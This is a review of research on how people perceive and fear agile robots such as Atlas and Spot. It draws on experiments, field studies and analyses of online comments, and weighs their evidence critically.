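*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* summarises a 2023 experiment by Kim and colleagues that fits that reading. They showed 369 people videos of robot baristas that looked mechanical, humanoid or android and worked either under human supervision or fully autonomously. People were most willing to use the fully autonomous humanoid. The setting was harmless, and making coffee without a supervisor doesn't suggest rebellion. As in the documentary experiment, a robot that looked humanoid but not fully human could be highly capable without putting people off.

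Perceived threat doesn't always lead to support for restrictions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read descriptions of an AI. Describing it as autonomous made AI in general seem more threatening than describing it as able to feel did, but had no effect on people's policy preferences. This doesn't contradict the opposition to research that Złotowski and colleagues found, because participants read about AI systems rather than watching videos of robots.

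Złotowski and colleagues varied, among other things, whether robots acted autonomously. People watching a clip of Atlas usually have to guess this, and two viewers of the same backflip may guess differently.

### Losing to a robot

Grundke (2023), in *Head and Heart*, had 104 students in Germany work through 40 word-association problems with the robot NAO on a video call. Whoever contributed more would get preference in a draw for 25 euros. The students received fake feedback. Half were told that NAO had supplied 80% of the solutions, and the other half that they had supplied 80% themselves.

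Grundke then measured *status threat*, with statements such as "Soon, this robot will have higher status at work than I will have." The average was 3.64 out of 7 among students who had apparently lost and 2.56 among those who had apparently won, a large difference. So a small mechanical humanoid can make people feel threatened by outperforming them at word puzzles.

This result does not necessarily contradict the 2016 null result, because the experiments differed in at least three ways. Grundke compared a robot that won with a robot that lost, a much sharper contrast than "better than humans" against "able to do the same tasks". The students had also lost to the robot themselves. Finally, they judged their own standing relative to one robot, whereas the film's viewers judged what robots in general would do to humanity.

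Students who felt more status threat were slightly more willing to interact with NAO (a correlation of .22), although Grundke had predicted the opposite. A second experiment, with 589 people in Germany, replaced NAO with a simulated AI that had no body. Losing again raised status threat (2.96 against 2.39), though by less than in the first experiment. Status threat again correlated with greater willingness to interact (.27), and people who had lost to the AI were more willing than people who had beaten it (4.79 against 4.12).

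Perceived usefulness predicted willingness far better than status threat did, with a correlation of .68, and people who found the AI useful also tended to feel more status threat. The simplest explanation is that they thought it was good at the job, so they expected both to benefit from it and to lose standing to it, not that they enjoyed being threatened. The status questions also partly measure people's predictions, and someone can calmly predict that a machine will overtake them.

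In *Anti Robot Speciesism*, videos persuaded some participants that robots could have conscious minds. These participants then rated robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness (5.06 against 4.08), yet expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff. Their ratings of the threat to safety and jobs did not change significantly.

These findings are encouraging for putting Atlas in a factory, where workers might be glad to have it do the lifting, but less so for putting a strong robot on a street. The students in Grundke's first experiment shared a task with NAO, and its skill could help them finish it, whereas a pedestrian who passes a strong robot at night doesn't benefit from its strength.

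### Strength and speed that people can see

None of the experiments so far showed people a robot doing anything athletic. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the demonstrated strength or agility of a modern humanoid and measured how threatened people feel. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing some people Atlas walking and others Atlas doing a backflip, giving both groups the same account of who controls it, and asking separate questions about injury, jobs and human uniqueness.

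Experiments with current humanoids have tended to vary things other than the robot's physical ability. In *CALM* (2026), a Booster T1 humanoid walked towards seated participants. The researchers varied its arm position and the room size but kept its commanded speed at 0.4 metres per second, a slow walk.

The closest test of visible ability used Spot, a robot dog. In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) developed a 12-item questionnaire about how dangerous a robot seems, covering nervousness and similar feelings, the likelihood of injury, how menacing the robot is, and how alert a person would be near it. Changing Spot's speed in front of people changed their danger ratings, in line with earlier research. This is evidence that a robot's movement affects fear of injury, but not evidence about robots that outperform humans, because a robot dog can move fast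 enough to alarm people while still being slower than they are.

The new scale may not separate different kinds of unease very well. In its first validation study, in which 340 people watched videos, the scale's four parts correlated with each other at .59 to .81, so people who found a robot menacing also tended to expect it to hurt them.

In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, participants rated TIAGo, a robot with an arm on a wheeled base, as more uncanny than Pepper, a wheeled humanoid with a friendly face, but as equally powerful and equally likely to produce fear. The researchers had expected larger robots to seem more powerful and therefore more frightening, and participants rated the Roomba, a small robot vacuum, as the least powerful of the three. But these robots differ in many ways besides size, and none is agile enough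 to jump.

People who explain in their own words why a humanoid would worry them may mention malfunctions or unpredictability rather than superiority. *Robots in the City* (2026) asked 25 people in South Korea to judge the safety of streets with robots, and 15 of them described what had mattered most. A man in his thirties was afraid of a malfunction, and had seen on YouTube that a humanoid moves "like a seizure" when it falls. A man in his twenties thought a delivery robot was unlikely to injure anyone, but a malfunctioning humanoid might. A woman in her thirties couldn't predict where the humanoid would go or tell what it was for.

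The first two were worried that a robot would fail. Grundke found a related reaction in two other online experiments, where people who watched videos of a person harming a robot were put off by the robot's apparent incompetence, even though the person had caused it. Strength could still matter a great deal to people who worry about failure, because a heavy, powerful robot does more harm when it falls or hits someone by mistake. They would have less to fear from an equally strong Atlas that never fell over.

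## Studies of people meeting moving robots

People who worry that a humanoid will malfunction have mostly seen one do so on video, where they were in no physical danger. Some researchers have instead brought people close to moving robots, or simulated doing so. Most of the robots were wheeled machines or robot dogs. The few humanoids stayed in one place or walked slowly, so applying these studies to a running Atlas requires extrapolation.

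### Speed and predictability

Findings are mixed on whether people feel less safe near faster robots. Haney, Ammons and Choi (2026), in *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, cite several experiments in which faster robots made people more anxious or less trusting, and others in which speed made no difference to how safe or comfortable people felt.

They then ran their own test in a simulated warehouse. Fifty-six adults from Morgantown, West Virginia, with an average age of about 25, wore 3D glasses in a room with screens for walls and floor. Each of them walked to a shelf 18 times, each time picking up a virtual box and putting it on a wheeled robot that had travelled to the same spot. The robot moved at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres per second (a brisk walk) and was 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres tall. The route ran straight down an aisle in half of the trials and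 curved around the end of a shelf in the other half.

On the straight route, speed had no effect on fear. On the curved route, average fear rose from 1.05 at the lowest speed to 1.29 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 6. Surprise also rose only on the curved route, from 1.32 to 1.72. These changes are small and near the bottom of the scale, and hardly anyone was frightened at any speed.

On the curved route, people trusted the robot most at the middle speed. They found it less reliable and less consistent when it moved fast or very slowly.

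Haney and colleagues think the straight route felt safer because people could see the robot better and tell what it would do. This may be why predictability can matter more than speed. Speed is a problem for a bystander mainly because it shortens the time she has to react, and she needs very little time if she already knows where the robot is going. A faster robot is harder to avoid when it might swerve or come around a corner.

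But the experiment doesn't isolate predictability, because the curved route also made the robot harder to see and took longer to walk. A cleaner test would have a robot cover the same distance in the same time, once smoothly and once in jerks. Any difference in fear would then have to come from how the robot moved rather than from its average speed.

The speeds tested were also low. The robot that won the 2026 Beijing half marathon averaged about 7 metres per second, more than four times the highest speed in the virtual warehouse. At that speed, even a robot moving in a straight line might frighten people, because they would have no time to correct a wrong guess about where it was going.

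### Size, approach and point of view

The virtual robot's height had no effect on fear. That conflicts with two earlier experiments that Haney and colleagues cite, in which people felt less safe when a taller physical robot approached them. The results may differ because participants knew a virtual robot couldn't hurt them. If people dislike tall robots because they are heavy and can topple, a simulation removes that danger. People may also be less wary of a machine that is helping them with a job.

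How a robot approaches people somewhat affects their impression of it. *Look Further* (2026) tested a delivery robot for residential buildings with 42 people, who met it head-on and at a blind corner. In the head-on meetings, people had a better impression of the robot when it could detect them from further away. At the blind corner, the robot's behaviour significantly affected ratings of safety, but not of smoothness or politeness. Many participants said afterwards that they had barely felt any difference, so better navigation may improve average ratings without most people noticing.

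The researchers excluded one of the 42 people for taking a clearly provocative stance towards the robot. That is reasonable in a navigation experiment, but robots on real streets will also meet people who provoke them.

*Point of View* (2026) found that robot paths people rated as sociable when watching from outside could be significantly more disturbing from a first-person view at close range. Passing distance affected how disturbing the robot was, and a nod of its head made it seem more sociable. The difference between viewpoints is a reason for caution about video evidence on agile robots, because clips usually show the robot from several metres away, while someone who meets one on a pavement may see it coming straight towards them.

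The people who take part in such experiments probably like robots more than most people do. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a mobile robot passed 32 pedestrians. The researchers expected volunteers to be biased in favour of robots, and 20 of the 32 were already familiar with them. The researchers told participants that the robot was autonomous throughout, although a trained operator steered it by remote control in some trials. Participants who knew that a skilled person was steering might have relaxed for that reason alone.

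### Leashes, vests and submissive robot dogs

Robot dogs are more like Atlas than warehouse robots are, because they have legs and are visibly agile. *Safe Spot* (2024) notes that there is still little evidence about how people feel around quadruped robots. Its experiment compared a dominant and a submissive version of Spot. Participants walked towards each version head-on once and crossed its path once.

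Participants reported feeling safer with the submissive Spot, but the version they met did not affect how they and the robot moved around each other. A city that judged its robots only by whether pedestrians swerved could therefore miss their discomfort.

Elliott Hauser and colleagues studied chance encounters with autonomous quadrupeds in 2023. Park, Van de Zande and colleagues report in *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot* that the study showed that signs of human control, such as a leash or a service vest, also made the robots seem safer and more approachable. They caution that much of the research on robot dogs used staged encounters and small samples.

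Leashes and vests probably reassure people because they make a robot dog more predictable and give bystanders some information about its operator. A bystander who sees a leash can tell that somebody is responsible for the robot and can guess that it will go where that person goes. A vest gives the bystander an idea of why the robot is there. The leash's effect has little to do with speed or strength, since a leashed robot is as heavy as an unleashed one and a strong one could drag its handler along. A leash held by a police officer might reassure some people and alarm others.

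### Heartbeats and sweat

People usually answer questionnaires about their reactions after the robot has gone. To measure reactions as they happened, Gupta, Shin and colleagues recorded 17 people's heartbeats and the tiny changes in their skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating, in *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (2024). The participants sat in an apartment setting while Spot and a smaller robot dog, Unitree's Go1, moved around autonomously without interacting with them.

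The signals indicated more stress when a robot was present than when participants watched a nature video before and after the session. They also indicated more stress when the robots were travelling through the room than when they were searching it. Whether participants sat alone or together made no significant difference. Two robots seemed more stressful than one when the researchers pooled everyone's data, but not when they compared each person's skin response with their own responses at other times.

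Gupta and colleagues suggest that searching robots may have been less stressful because they spent more time near people, so people could get used to them. The researchers had not yet tested this explanation. If it is right, a robot that hurries past could be more stressful than one that lingers.

Excitement makes people sweat too, so sweat and heart rate aren't necessarily a more reliable measure of fear than a questionnaire. The study also used a very calming nature video as its comparison, and a stranger or a large dog walking through the room might have produced the same change. The study shows that people's bodies react to a robot dog nearby. To show that they react with fear, researchers would need to record the same signals while people watched something equally surprising and harmless.

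### Trust after a robot makes mistakes

The robots in these experiments mostly did what their designers intended. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues measured trust before and after a robot dog failed (*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 2025). The robot, a Unitree Go2 with an arm, a small screen and a speaker, worked with 30 students at Virginia Tech on two tasks modelled on construction work: delivering foam bricks and counting the ones left in storage.

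In the delivery task, the students' average trust was 65 out of 100 before they worked with the robot. It rose to 77 after the robot succeeded and showed a happy face, then fell to 57 when the robot failed. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 66. In the counting task, trust was 74 after a success, 54 after a failure and 62 after the apology.

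The failure most damaged people's belief that the robot met the needs of the task, which fell from 86 to 41 in the delivery task. The apology mostly made the robot seem friendlier and more communicative, and did less to make it seem competent. This reaction is sensible because an apology isn't evidence that the robot will succeed next time.

It is unclear how much the apology itself helped. Every failure came with one, so no group of students saw the robot fail and then waited without an apology. Some of the trust might have come back without the sad face.

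*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (*Science Robotics*, July 2026) is a more elaborate study of robot errors. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a wheeled humanoid with a friendly face, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of the men, and spoke the same words to the others without moving.

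In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, men chatted with the robot Pepper, chose items for surviving on a desert island and ranked paintings, and Pepper tried to change their minds. It behaved well in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted them, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad arguments.

The men's trust fell sharply with both versions of Pepper, and its influence on their choices fell by more than half. When the expressive version made errors, activity also increased in brain areas that people use to reason about other minds. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the men took the expressive robot's errors as rudeness and the motionless robot's errors more as technical faults.

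Oxytocin, a hormone people associate with love and bonding, rose when the robot made errors. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), men with more oxytocin during the expressive robot's errors trusted it less and took its advice less often. The researchers suggest that the hormone reflected suspicion. Their analysis linking brain activity to oxytocin, and oxytocin to trust, was exploratory and had about 25 men in each group, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

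The errors always came in the last round, so boredom or tiredness may explain part of the decline in trust, but probably not most of it, given how annoying the robot had become.

Pepper behaved rudely and the robot dog failed at errands, but neither kind of error could injure anyone. A person who saw a 90-kilogram humanoid stumble might trust it less and also fear it more, and an apology would not reduce the danger from its weight. If the brain results hold up, a plainly mechanical robot such as Atlas might at least avoid the extra penalty for seeming rude.

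Survey evidence on reliability is weaker than it looks. El Hafi, Onishi and colleagues (*Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars*, 2025) surveyed visitors to Avatar Land, a 19-day public event in Osaka in 2024. The survey included 333 people who had tried a demonstration in which three wheeled robots fetched household objects. Of these, 39% said they were very likely to use such robots, and 35% said they would if the conditions were right. The paper concludes that people were hesitant mainly about whether the robots could complete tasks reliably.

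That conclusion is based mainly on three people's answers. Only eight of the 333 said they did not want to use the robots, and three of those chose "Could not use well" as a reason, which might equally mean they found the robots hard to operate. The survey listed cost and fragility as possible reasons but not fear, so it couldn't have detected much fear even if visitors had felt it.

### Driving Spot in a shopping mall

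In the summer of 2025, Park and colleagues ran a much larger study of contact with an agile robot in an American shopping mall. They tested whether driving Spot has an *exposure effect*, a change in attitude caused by seeing, meeting or operating a robot. They worked at a free ten-week exhibition with 10,943 recorded visitors. An Atlas was also on display, but it stood still beside a looping video.

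Visitors who wanted to drive Spot first answered a short survey on a tablet. They then sat at a desk and used a simplified game controller to steer the robot through an area of about 4.3 by 4.9 metres, where it could step over low obstacles, crouch under a barrier and tilt its body. The researchers changed the scenery every few weeks to resemble a factory, a home, a hospital or a disaster site. Staff stood by with an emergency stop. The median drive lasted 3.5 minutes. Afterwards, people answered most of the survey questions again.

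The analysis covers 753 people aged eight and over, a third of them under 18. They rated from one to five how comfortable they would feel encountering a robot in each of five settings, and how well "this robot" would work there.

| Setting | Comfort before driving | Change | Suitability before driving | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 4.03 | +0.21 | 4.02 | +0.15 |
| Office | 3.66 | +0.19 | 3.41 | +0.29 |
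| Outdoors or disaster | 3.42 | +0.46 | 4.20 | +0.08 |
| Hospital | 3.39 | +0.23 | 3.32 | +0.22 |
| Home | 3.31 | +0.21 | 3.23 | +0.33 |

All ten averages rose by a statistically significant amount. The gains extended to settings people had not driven in. Driving Spot through a mock home, for example, also raised comfort with robots in hospitals and offices. In the outdoor row, comfort differed widely from expected usefulness. Before driving, people thought Spot would work better outdoors or in a disaster than anywhere else, but they were much less comfortable about encountering a robot there than in a factory.

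When people were asked afterwards how they felt, 73.9% chose "excited", 49.5% "happy", 12.2% "nervous" and 4.8% "scared". The 158 people who described a memorable moment mostly mentioned how Spot walked, tilted or avoided obstacles, and about 2% mentioned its size and physical presence. The share who wanted a robot for entertainment or play rose from 7.5% to 19.4%, and fewer people mentioned heavy labour.

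Average comfort rose, but driving Spot must have left some visitors less comfortable. In every setting except the outdoor one, individual changes varied too much for everyone to have become more comfortable or stayed the same. Gaps between groups narrowed, but some remained. Women's average comfort with a robot at home was 3.34 after driving, still below the men's average of 3.48 before driving.

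The study had no control group, so it is hard to say what caused the gains. People answered the same questions twice within about a quarter of an hour, with a free and enjoyable activity in between, and their hosts were still nearby. Some may have given higher ratings the second time because they were in a good mood or wanted to be polite. A comparison group that spent four minutes on a pleasant activity without a robot would have shown how much of the increase to expect from these effects alone.

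The drivers were also self-selected. They made up about 7% of the exhibition's visitors. Those visitors had already chosen to enter a room full of robots, and anyone who found Spot frightening could keep walking. The low figure for fear therefore can't be used to estimate how many shoppers would be scared of Spot. It also doesn't show that driving reduced fear, because the first survey didn't ask about emotions.

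Nobody followed up with the participants, so the gains might have lasted for years or faded within minutes. Sending people the same questions a month later would be fairly easy, and the answers would be more useful than data from another few hundred drivers.

Three of the five researchers worked at the RAI Institute. Marc Raibert, who founded Boston Dynamics, set up the institute in 2022 with money from Hyundai, which had bought control of Boston Dynamics the year before. The paper contains no statement on funding or conflicts of interest. The connection is a reason for an independent team to repeat the study, though it doesn't mean the numbers are wrong.

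Some visitors had watched other people drive the robot before they took the first survey, but this made no detectable difference to their comfort or to how suitable they thought the robot was. This side result is the comparison most relevant to ordinary exposure. It is weak evidence because nobody assigned visitors to watch, but it fits the idea that driving the robot mattered more than seeing it.

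The other experiments provide little evidence of exposure effects. In the virtual warehouse, people trusted the robot more and were less surprised by it over the trials, but their fear, which was very low from the start, didn't change. Park and colleagues describe earlier findings on exposure as inconsistent.

### Driving a robot and walking past one

*Robots in the City*, the South Korean study in which people worried about malfunctioning humanoids, produced much less favourable results. Its 25 human respondents compared pairs of computer-generated images of three streets in Seoul. Both images in a pair showed the same street at the same time of day, but with a different robot or none. Respondents had to choose the street that looked safer, with no option for a tie. (Most of the paper concerns the choices of AI models playing made-up people, which are not evidence about human reactions.)

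When choosing between a street with a humanoid and the same street without a robot, respondents picked the street with the humanoid in 19% of daytime trials and 37% of night-time trials. For a small wheeled delivery robot, the figures were 51% by day and 68% at night, so people weren't objecting to robots in general. One woman explained that the delivery robot's light made a dark street feel safer.

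The comments show why the humanoid did better after dark. One man wrote that a robot was something to rely on when a street felt dangerous, but felt like a threat when the street was already safe. Another wondered whether the humanoid could help him in an emergency. A woman in her twenties wrote that it would be "very scary" to meet one at night. Darkness makes protection more valuable and an unfamiliar figure more alarming, and people differ in which they feel more strongly.

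With 25 volunteers each judging three streets, these percentages could easily be off by ten points or more. The 19% figure doesn't mean that the other 81% were afraid, because a respondent who very slightly preferred the street without a robot counts the same as one who was terrified. The respondents had also read that the humanoid patrols the street and helps pedestrians. This may have reassured some of them, while others may have disliked the idea of a patrol. They saw the humanoid only in a still picture, so their answers don't reflect any reaction to its movement.

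Being in control of a robot probably helps people feel comfortable with it, because driving a robot removes most of the things that make a strange one worrying. Comparing the mall and Seoul studies can't prove this, though, because one used a real robot dog and the other a picture of a humanoid, they asked different questions, and people in the two countries may differ in how used they are to robots.

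A person driving Spot knows where it will go next, who is operating it and what it is for, and can stop it by letting go of the controller. In the mall, a member of staff could also stop it. The drivers' desk was outside the enclosed driving area, so they could judge the robot's agility without any risk that it would walk into them.

A pedestrian who meets a humanoid has none of these advantages. She didn't choose the meeting, has to guess the robot's next move, and may not know whether a person or a program controls it. The robot could also fall on her. She may get nothing in return unless she needs help or feels safer with a robot watching the street. If robots pass her many times without incident, she might become comfortable with them, or she might just learn to avoid them by crossing the road early.

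A better experiment would randomly assign people to drive a robot, watch a stranger drive it, or walk past it without an explanation, then ask all three groups a month later how they would feel about meeting one on their own street. Running it with both Spot and a humanoid could show whether the reaction depends on the robot's body or on who controls it.

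## What online comments show about viral robot videos

Most people have seen robot dogs and humanoids only in videos, and some of them leave comments. Researchers have collected several hundred thousand of these comments. One advantage over questionnaires is that nobody wrote the comments to please an experimenter. But they come only from people who chose to comment, and many are jokes.

### The videos and the accidents

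In February 2015, Boston Dynamics released a video in which an employee kicks the robot Spot to show that it can keep its balance. So many people on Twitter felt sorry for it that the animal-rights group PETA responded, as Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel recount in *I saw it on YouTube!* (2020). PETA said that it "won't lose sleep over this incident", but that most reasonable people dislike even the idea of such violence.

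A year later, the company posted a clip in which a man with a hockey stick pushes Atlas while it is trying to work. By May 2025 the clip had 40.7 million views and about 47,000 comments, according to *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction* (Tolj, Neef and Bruno, 2026). Google owned Boston Dynamics in 2016, and Google's public-relations staff did not welcome the attention. Courtney Hohne, a director of communications, wrote in internal emails that people were starting to describe the robot as "terrifying, ready to take humans' jobs". She suggested that colleagues "distance X from this video", referring to Google's experimental laboratory. Bloomberg News reported the emails, and Hsu quotes them in *Google Steps Away from Humanoid Robot PR Problem*.

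Google's parent company, Alphabet, decided to sell Boston Dynamics at around the same time. Bloomberg's sources said the main reason was that walking robots seemed unlikely to become a commercial product within the next few years, so frightened commenters probably had little to do with the decision.

In May 2018, Boston Dynamics posted a 34-second video of Atlas jogging across grass and hopping over a log. It drew more than 900,000 views in a day. *Tech company's jogging humanoid robot scares the internet* (Holley, 2018) quotes one viewer who told Atlas "So proud of you!" and another who imagined it charging at a ranch with an axe. In December 2020, the company had Atlas and Spot dance to "Do You Love Me" by the Contours. The largest collection of YouTube comments and the main collection of tweets both end in August 2020, so neither includes reactions to the dance.

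More recent clips often come from people other than the manufacturers. In January 2025, a fan channel posted a 15-second clip of the American streamers Kai Cenat and Fanum kicking and mocking a humanoid. The clip had 18.5 million views by May.

In December 2025, a clip of a Unitree G1 kicking an engineer spread widely, and Elon Musk replied to it with a laughing emoji. The engineer was operating the robot. It was copying his movements through motion capture, according to news reports collected in *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. According to one report, a delay between his movement and the robot's caused the kick. He was in pain, but there is no sign that he was badly hurt. A Taiwanese news outlet nonetheless ran a headline saying that a Chinese AI robot had rebelled.

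Viewers also need to know what was controlling the robot that kicked a small child during a performance in China. If a person was steering it, the kick was at least partly that person's mistake. If the robot was following a fixed routine, it would have kicked anything in the same place. The clip would show bad judgement by the robot only if the robot was choosing its own movements, and a few seconds of footage can't show whether it was.

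### How a program scores a comment

Researchers usually use software to analyze large numbers of comments. The simplest kind looks up each word in a list. Ratajczyk (2022), in *Shape of the Uncanny Valley and Emotional Attitudes Toward Robots*, scored 224,544 comments with AFINN, a list that rates emotional words from −5 to 5. The program adds up each comment's word scores. "This is awesome. Amazing!" gets 8, because "awesome" and "amazing" each score 4. "It'll be scary when they put guns in their hands" gets −3, with −2 for "scary" and −1 for "guns".

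Scoring comments by adding up values for their words can misread jokes. Suppose an amused viewer watches Spot dance to a pop song and types "We're doomed." If "doomed" scores −2, the same as "scary", his comment counts as negative, although he enjoyed the video. A worried viewer types "Oh, awesome. We're doomed." Her comment scores 4 for "awesome" and −2 for "doomed", for a positive total of 2. The worried viewer is therefore rated more positive than the amused one, and collecting more comments wouldn't fix this if people keep joking in the same way.

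Ratajczyk's program also ignored negation, so "not scary" scored the same as "scary". He had tried reversing the scores of the words in any sentence that contained "not", but many commenters don't use full stops, so a single "not" could reverse a whole comment.

Language models handle jokes and film references better than word lists do, partly because they can recognize Skynet, for example, as the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Tolj and colleagues had two people label 900 comments as positive, neutral or negative, then tested six programs on the 682 comments on which both people agreed. VADER, a word list with added rules for things like negation and emphasis, matched the human labels 62.5% of the time. The best language model, Google's small Gemma 3 4B, matched them 84.6% of the time.

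That gap probably overstates the language models' advantage over VADER. The models had instructions for labelling pity and jokes about revenge, as well as examples from the human-labelled comments, while VADER had neither. The human labels also weren't very reliable, since the two people disagreed about roughly a quarter of the 900 comments.

All six programs agreed on only 27% of the 103,413 comments. Tolj and colleagues relied partly on this subset because its labels were more trustworthy, but they acknowledge that sarcastic and ambivalent comments were the most likely to be excluded.

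### Tweets about Spot

The most detailed evidence on Spot comes from an analysis of 88,970 English-language tweets about it and earlier Boston Dynamics robot dogs, written between 2007 and 2020. Writing in The Conversation, the researchers reported dark humour, sarcasm and suspicion about what the robots were for, with recurring references to the military, Google and killer robots from films.

In the full analysis, which used VADER, positive tweets outnumbered negative ones in 103 of 117 months. February 2018 was an exception, with 35.5% of tweets negative and 28.0% positive. Boston Dynamics had just released a video in which one Spot opens a door for another. In April 2020, when the news was about Spot helping hospital staff keep their distance from Covid patients, 55.8% were positive.

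These figures probably overstate how happy people were with Spot, because sarcastic uses of "great" and "awesome" counted as praise, as did a tweet welcoming the robot dogs as humanity's "inevitable future overlords". The researchers therefore also read the most common emotional words in context, and found that people often paired "terrifying" with a compliment such as "adorable" or "hilarious".

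The word "doomed" appeared 300 times in the data. In 154 of those cases, people were sharing an article from the technology site Engadget about Cheetah, an earlier and faster Boston Dynamics robot. The article contained the line "Let's face it, we're doomed", so more than half of the uses repeated a single journalist's joke. Some of the people who shared it may have been worried too, but counting the word can't show how many.

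Boston Dynamics released a video in eight of the ten busiest months. The company therefore had a lot of influence over which robot behaviour people reacted to.

### Whether commenters fear strong robots more

Ratajczyk analyzed 224,544 comments on 1,515 short videos of 33 robots. He averaged the comments' sentiment scores for each robot and compared them with ratings of human likeness from a public database. Comments on more humanlike robots were more negative and used words such as "creepy" and "eerie" more often. Human likeness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in average score between robots.

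This trend is less certain than the number of comments makes it seem, because the comparison is between 33 robots, and only six of them, including Sophia and Erica, looked very human. If those six happened to appear in odd videos, the videos could have produced much of the trend.

Atlas and Spot fell into the least humanlike group, whose most characteristic adjectives included "good", "cool" and "awesome". But the group's 17 entries counted equally, and several were toys or small home robots such as Cozmo, so the average could have hidden a good deal of fear about Atlas.

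Ratajczyk also tested whether taller robots seem more dangerous. Taller robots drew more negative comments, but not significantly more words about threat. A likelier explanation, based on his data, is that people talk about small robots as fun to play with, which makes comments about them more positive.

The threat result is weak because it depends on a word list taken from a thesaurus. The list includes "parlous", "jeopardizing" and "venturesome", but not "scary", "terrifying" or "kill", so a comment saying that Atlas would kill us all would have added nothing to the robot's threat score. A list drawn from what people write under videos of Atlas might produce a different result.

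Having people read and label the comments can avoid some of these problems. For *The Public's Perception of Humanlike Robots* (2017), Strait, Aguillon and colleagues took 50 comments from each of 24 videos. Three research assistants who didn't know the hypotheses labelled the relevant comments, and the study used the majority label. Remarks about creepiness were more common under videos of very humanlike robots. Fears of a technology takeover did not depend on how human the robot looked. Sexual remarks about female-looking robots outnumbered remarks about creepiness and takeover combined. A follow-up with 1,788 comments, *Uncanny, sexy, and threatening robots* (2021), had mostly similar results, and found fewer negative attitudes towards moderately humanlike robots than towards very humanlike ones.

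None of the 24 videos showed Atlas or Spot. The mechanical-looking robots were mostly slow or stationary machines such as Pepper and Baxter, yet people still worried about a robot takeover. A comment about Skynet under a video of an Atlas backflip therefore isn't good evidence that the backflip caused the worry, because the same person might have written it under a video of a slow robot.

### Commenters and assigned viewers

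The 2016 Atlas clip has about one comment for every 865 views. Commenters may be more afraid of robots than most people, fonder of them, or more inclined to comment on videos. YouTube doesn't give researchers commenters' ages or other background details, and it recommends robot videos to people who already watch them. Later commenters may also copy the tone of earlier ones. The share of comments that express fear therefore can't be used to estimate the share of the public that feels it.

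Many comments express no attitude to the robot. In a doctoral dissertation on 16 social robots, Wasielewska found 5,762 expressions of attitudes in 29,365 comments. In *'It is really interesting how that small robot impacts humans.'* (2022), Łupkowski, Danilewicz and colleagues compared Reddit and YouTube comments about Vector, a fist-sized home robot. Almost 20% of the comments on each site expressed attitudes towards it, but the mix of attitudes differed. The Reddit comments came from a forum devoted to the robot, where more of the commenters might be owners.

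Likes don't show whether viewers trust or fear a robot, because people can enjoy a video of something that frightens them. In *Public Perception of Android Robots*, Vlachos and Tan (2018) analysed 10,301 comments on four videos of androids. About 87% of the votes on the videos were likes, which they took as a sign of optimism about androids or enjoyment of the videos. Yet one of the three main topics in the comments included words such as "creepy", "kill" and "Skynet".

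Comments also can't show that a video changed anyone's mind, because nobody asked the commenters what they thought beforehand. The difference between the tweets from February 2018 and April 2020 doesn't mean that people had warmed to Spot, because different people may have been tweeting, and they were reacting to a different use of the robot.

Küster and colleagues paid 160 people to watch one randomly assigned video online. The video showed either a Roomba vacuum cleaner or one of two robots, Atlas or Spot, demonstrating its abilities or being hit or obstructed by a person. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they associated robots with words such as "scary" and "dangerous" on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 4.64 after the Spot videos, 4.22 after the Atlas videos and 3.13 after the Roomba video.

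Participants were randomly assigned to the videos, so the difference is probably an effect of what they watched. But viewers of Spot and Atlas still scored slightly below the midpoint of the scale, on average. They were also more hopeful about artificial intelligence than people who had watched the Roomba (5.49 and 5.31, compared with 4.85, out of 7). Their overall concern about AI was not significantly higher, though they worried more about jobs when that question was analyzed separately.

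The experiment doesn't show that strength or agility caused the discomfort, since Spot and Atlas were also less familiar than the Roomba. The researchers measured attitudes only once, right after the video, so the effect could have faded within hours.

One of the study's smaller results is a useful check on the comments. About 65 people who saw a robot mistreated rated the person's behaviour from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), and the average was 3.91 for Spot and 3.13 for Atlas. These participants did not choose which video they saw, and they were close to neutral about the treatment of Spot. The angry tweets of 2015 alone would have suggested a much lower rating.

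### Pity and fear for the same robot

Tolj and colleagues analysed 103,413 comments on 13 videos of people kicking, taunting or otherwise mistreating humanoids, robot dogs and wheeled delivery robots. Among the comments on which all six programs agreed, most were negative for every type of robot, and the type made almost no difference. About 80% of the humanoid comments were from the 2016 Atlas clip, so the humanoid results mostly reflect that one video.

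The language models were instructed to classify pity for the robot and anger at its attacker as "negative", along with predictions that robots will take revenge, so a negative comment isn't necessarily hostile to robots. This grouping is reasonable if the aim is to separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, but it makes the totals useless as a measure of fear.

The phrases people used are more informative than the sentiment scores. Three of the scoring programs, VADER and two older language models, often agreed. "Poor robot" appeared 379 times in the comments on humanoids that all three scored as negative, and "Skynet" appeared 365 times in those that all three scored as neutral.

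One person can easily feel both pity and fear, though these phrases could come from separate groups of people. A shove makes Atlas look like a victim and also shows that it is hard to knock over. Viewers can pity the robot for what someone is doing to it now and fear what it could do to people later. Those who comment that robots will remember the abuse and get their revenge combine the two, usually as a joke, by imagining that the robot has a grievance and the strength to act on it.

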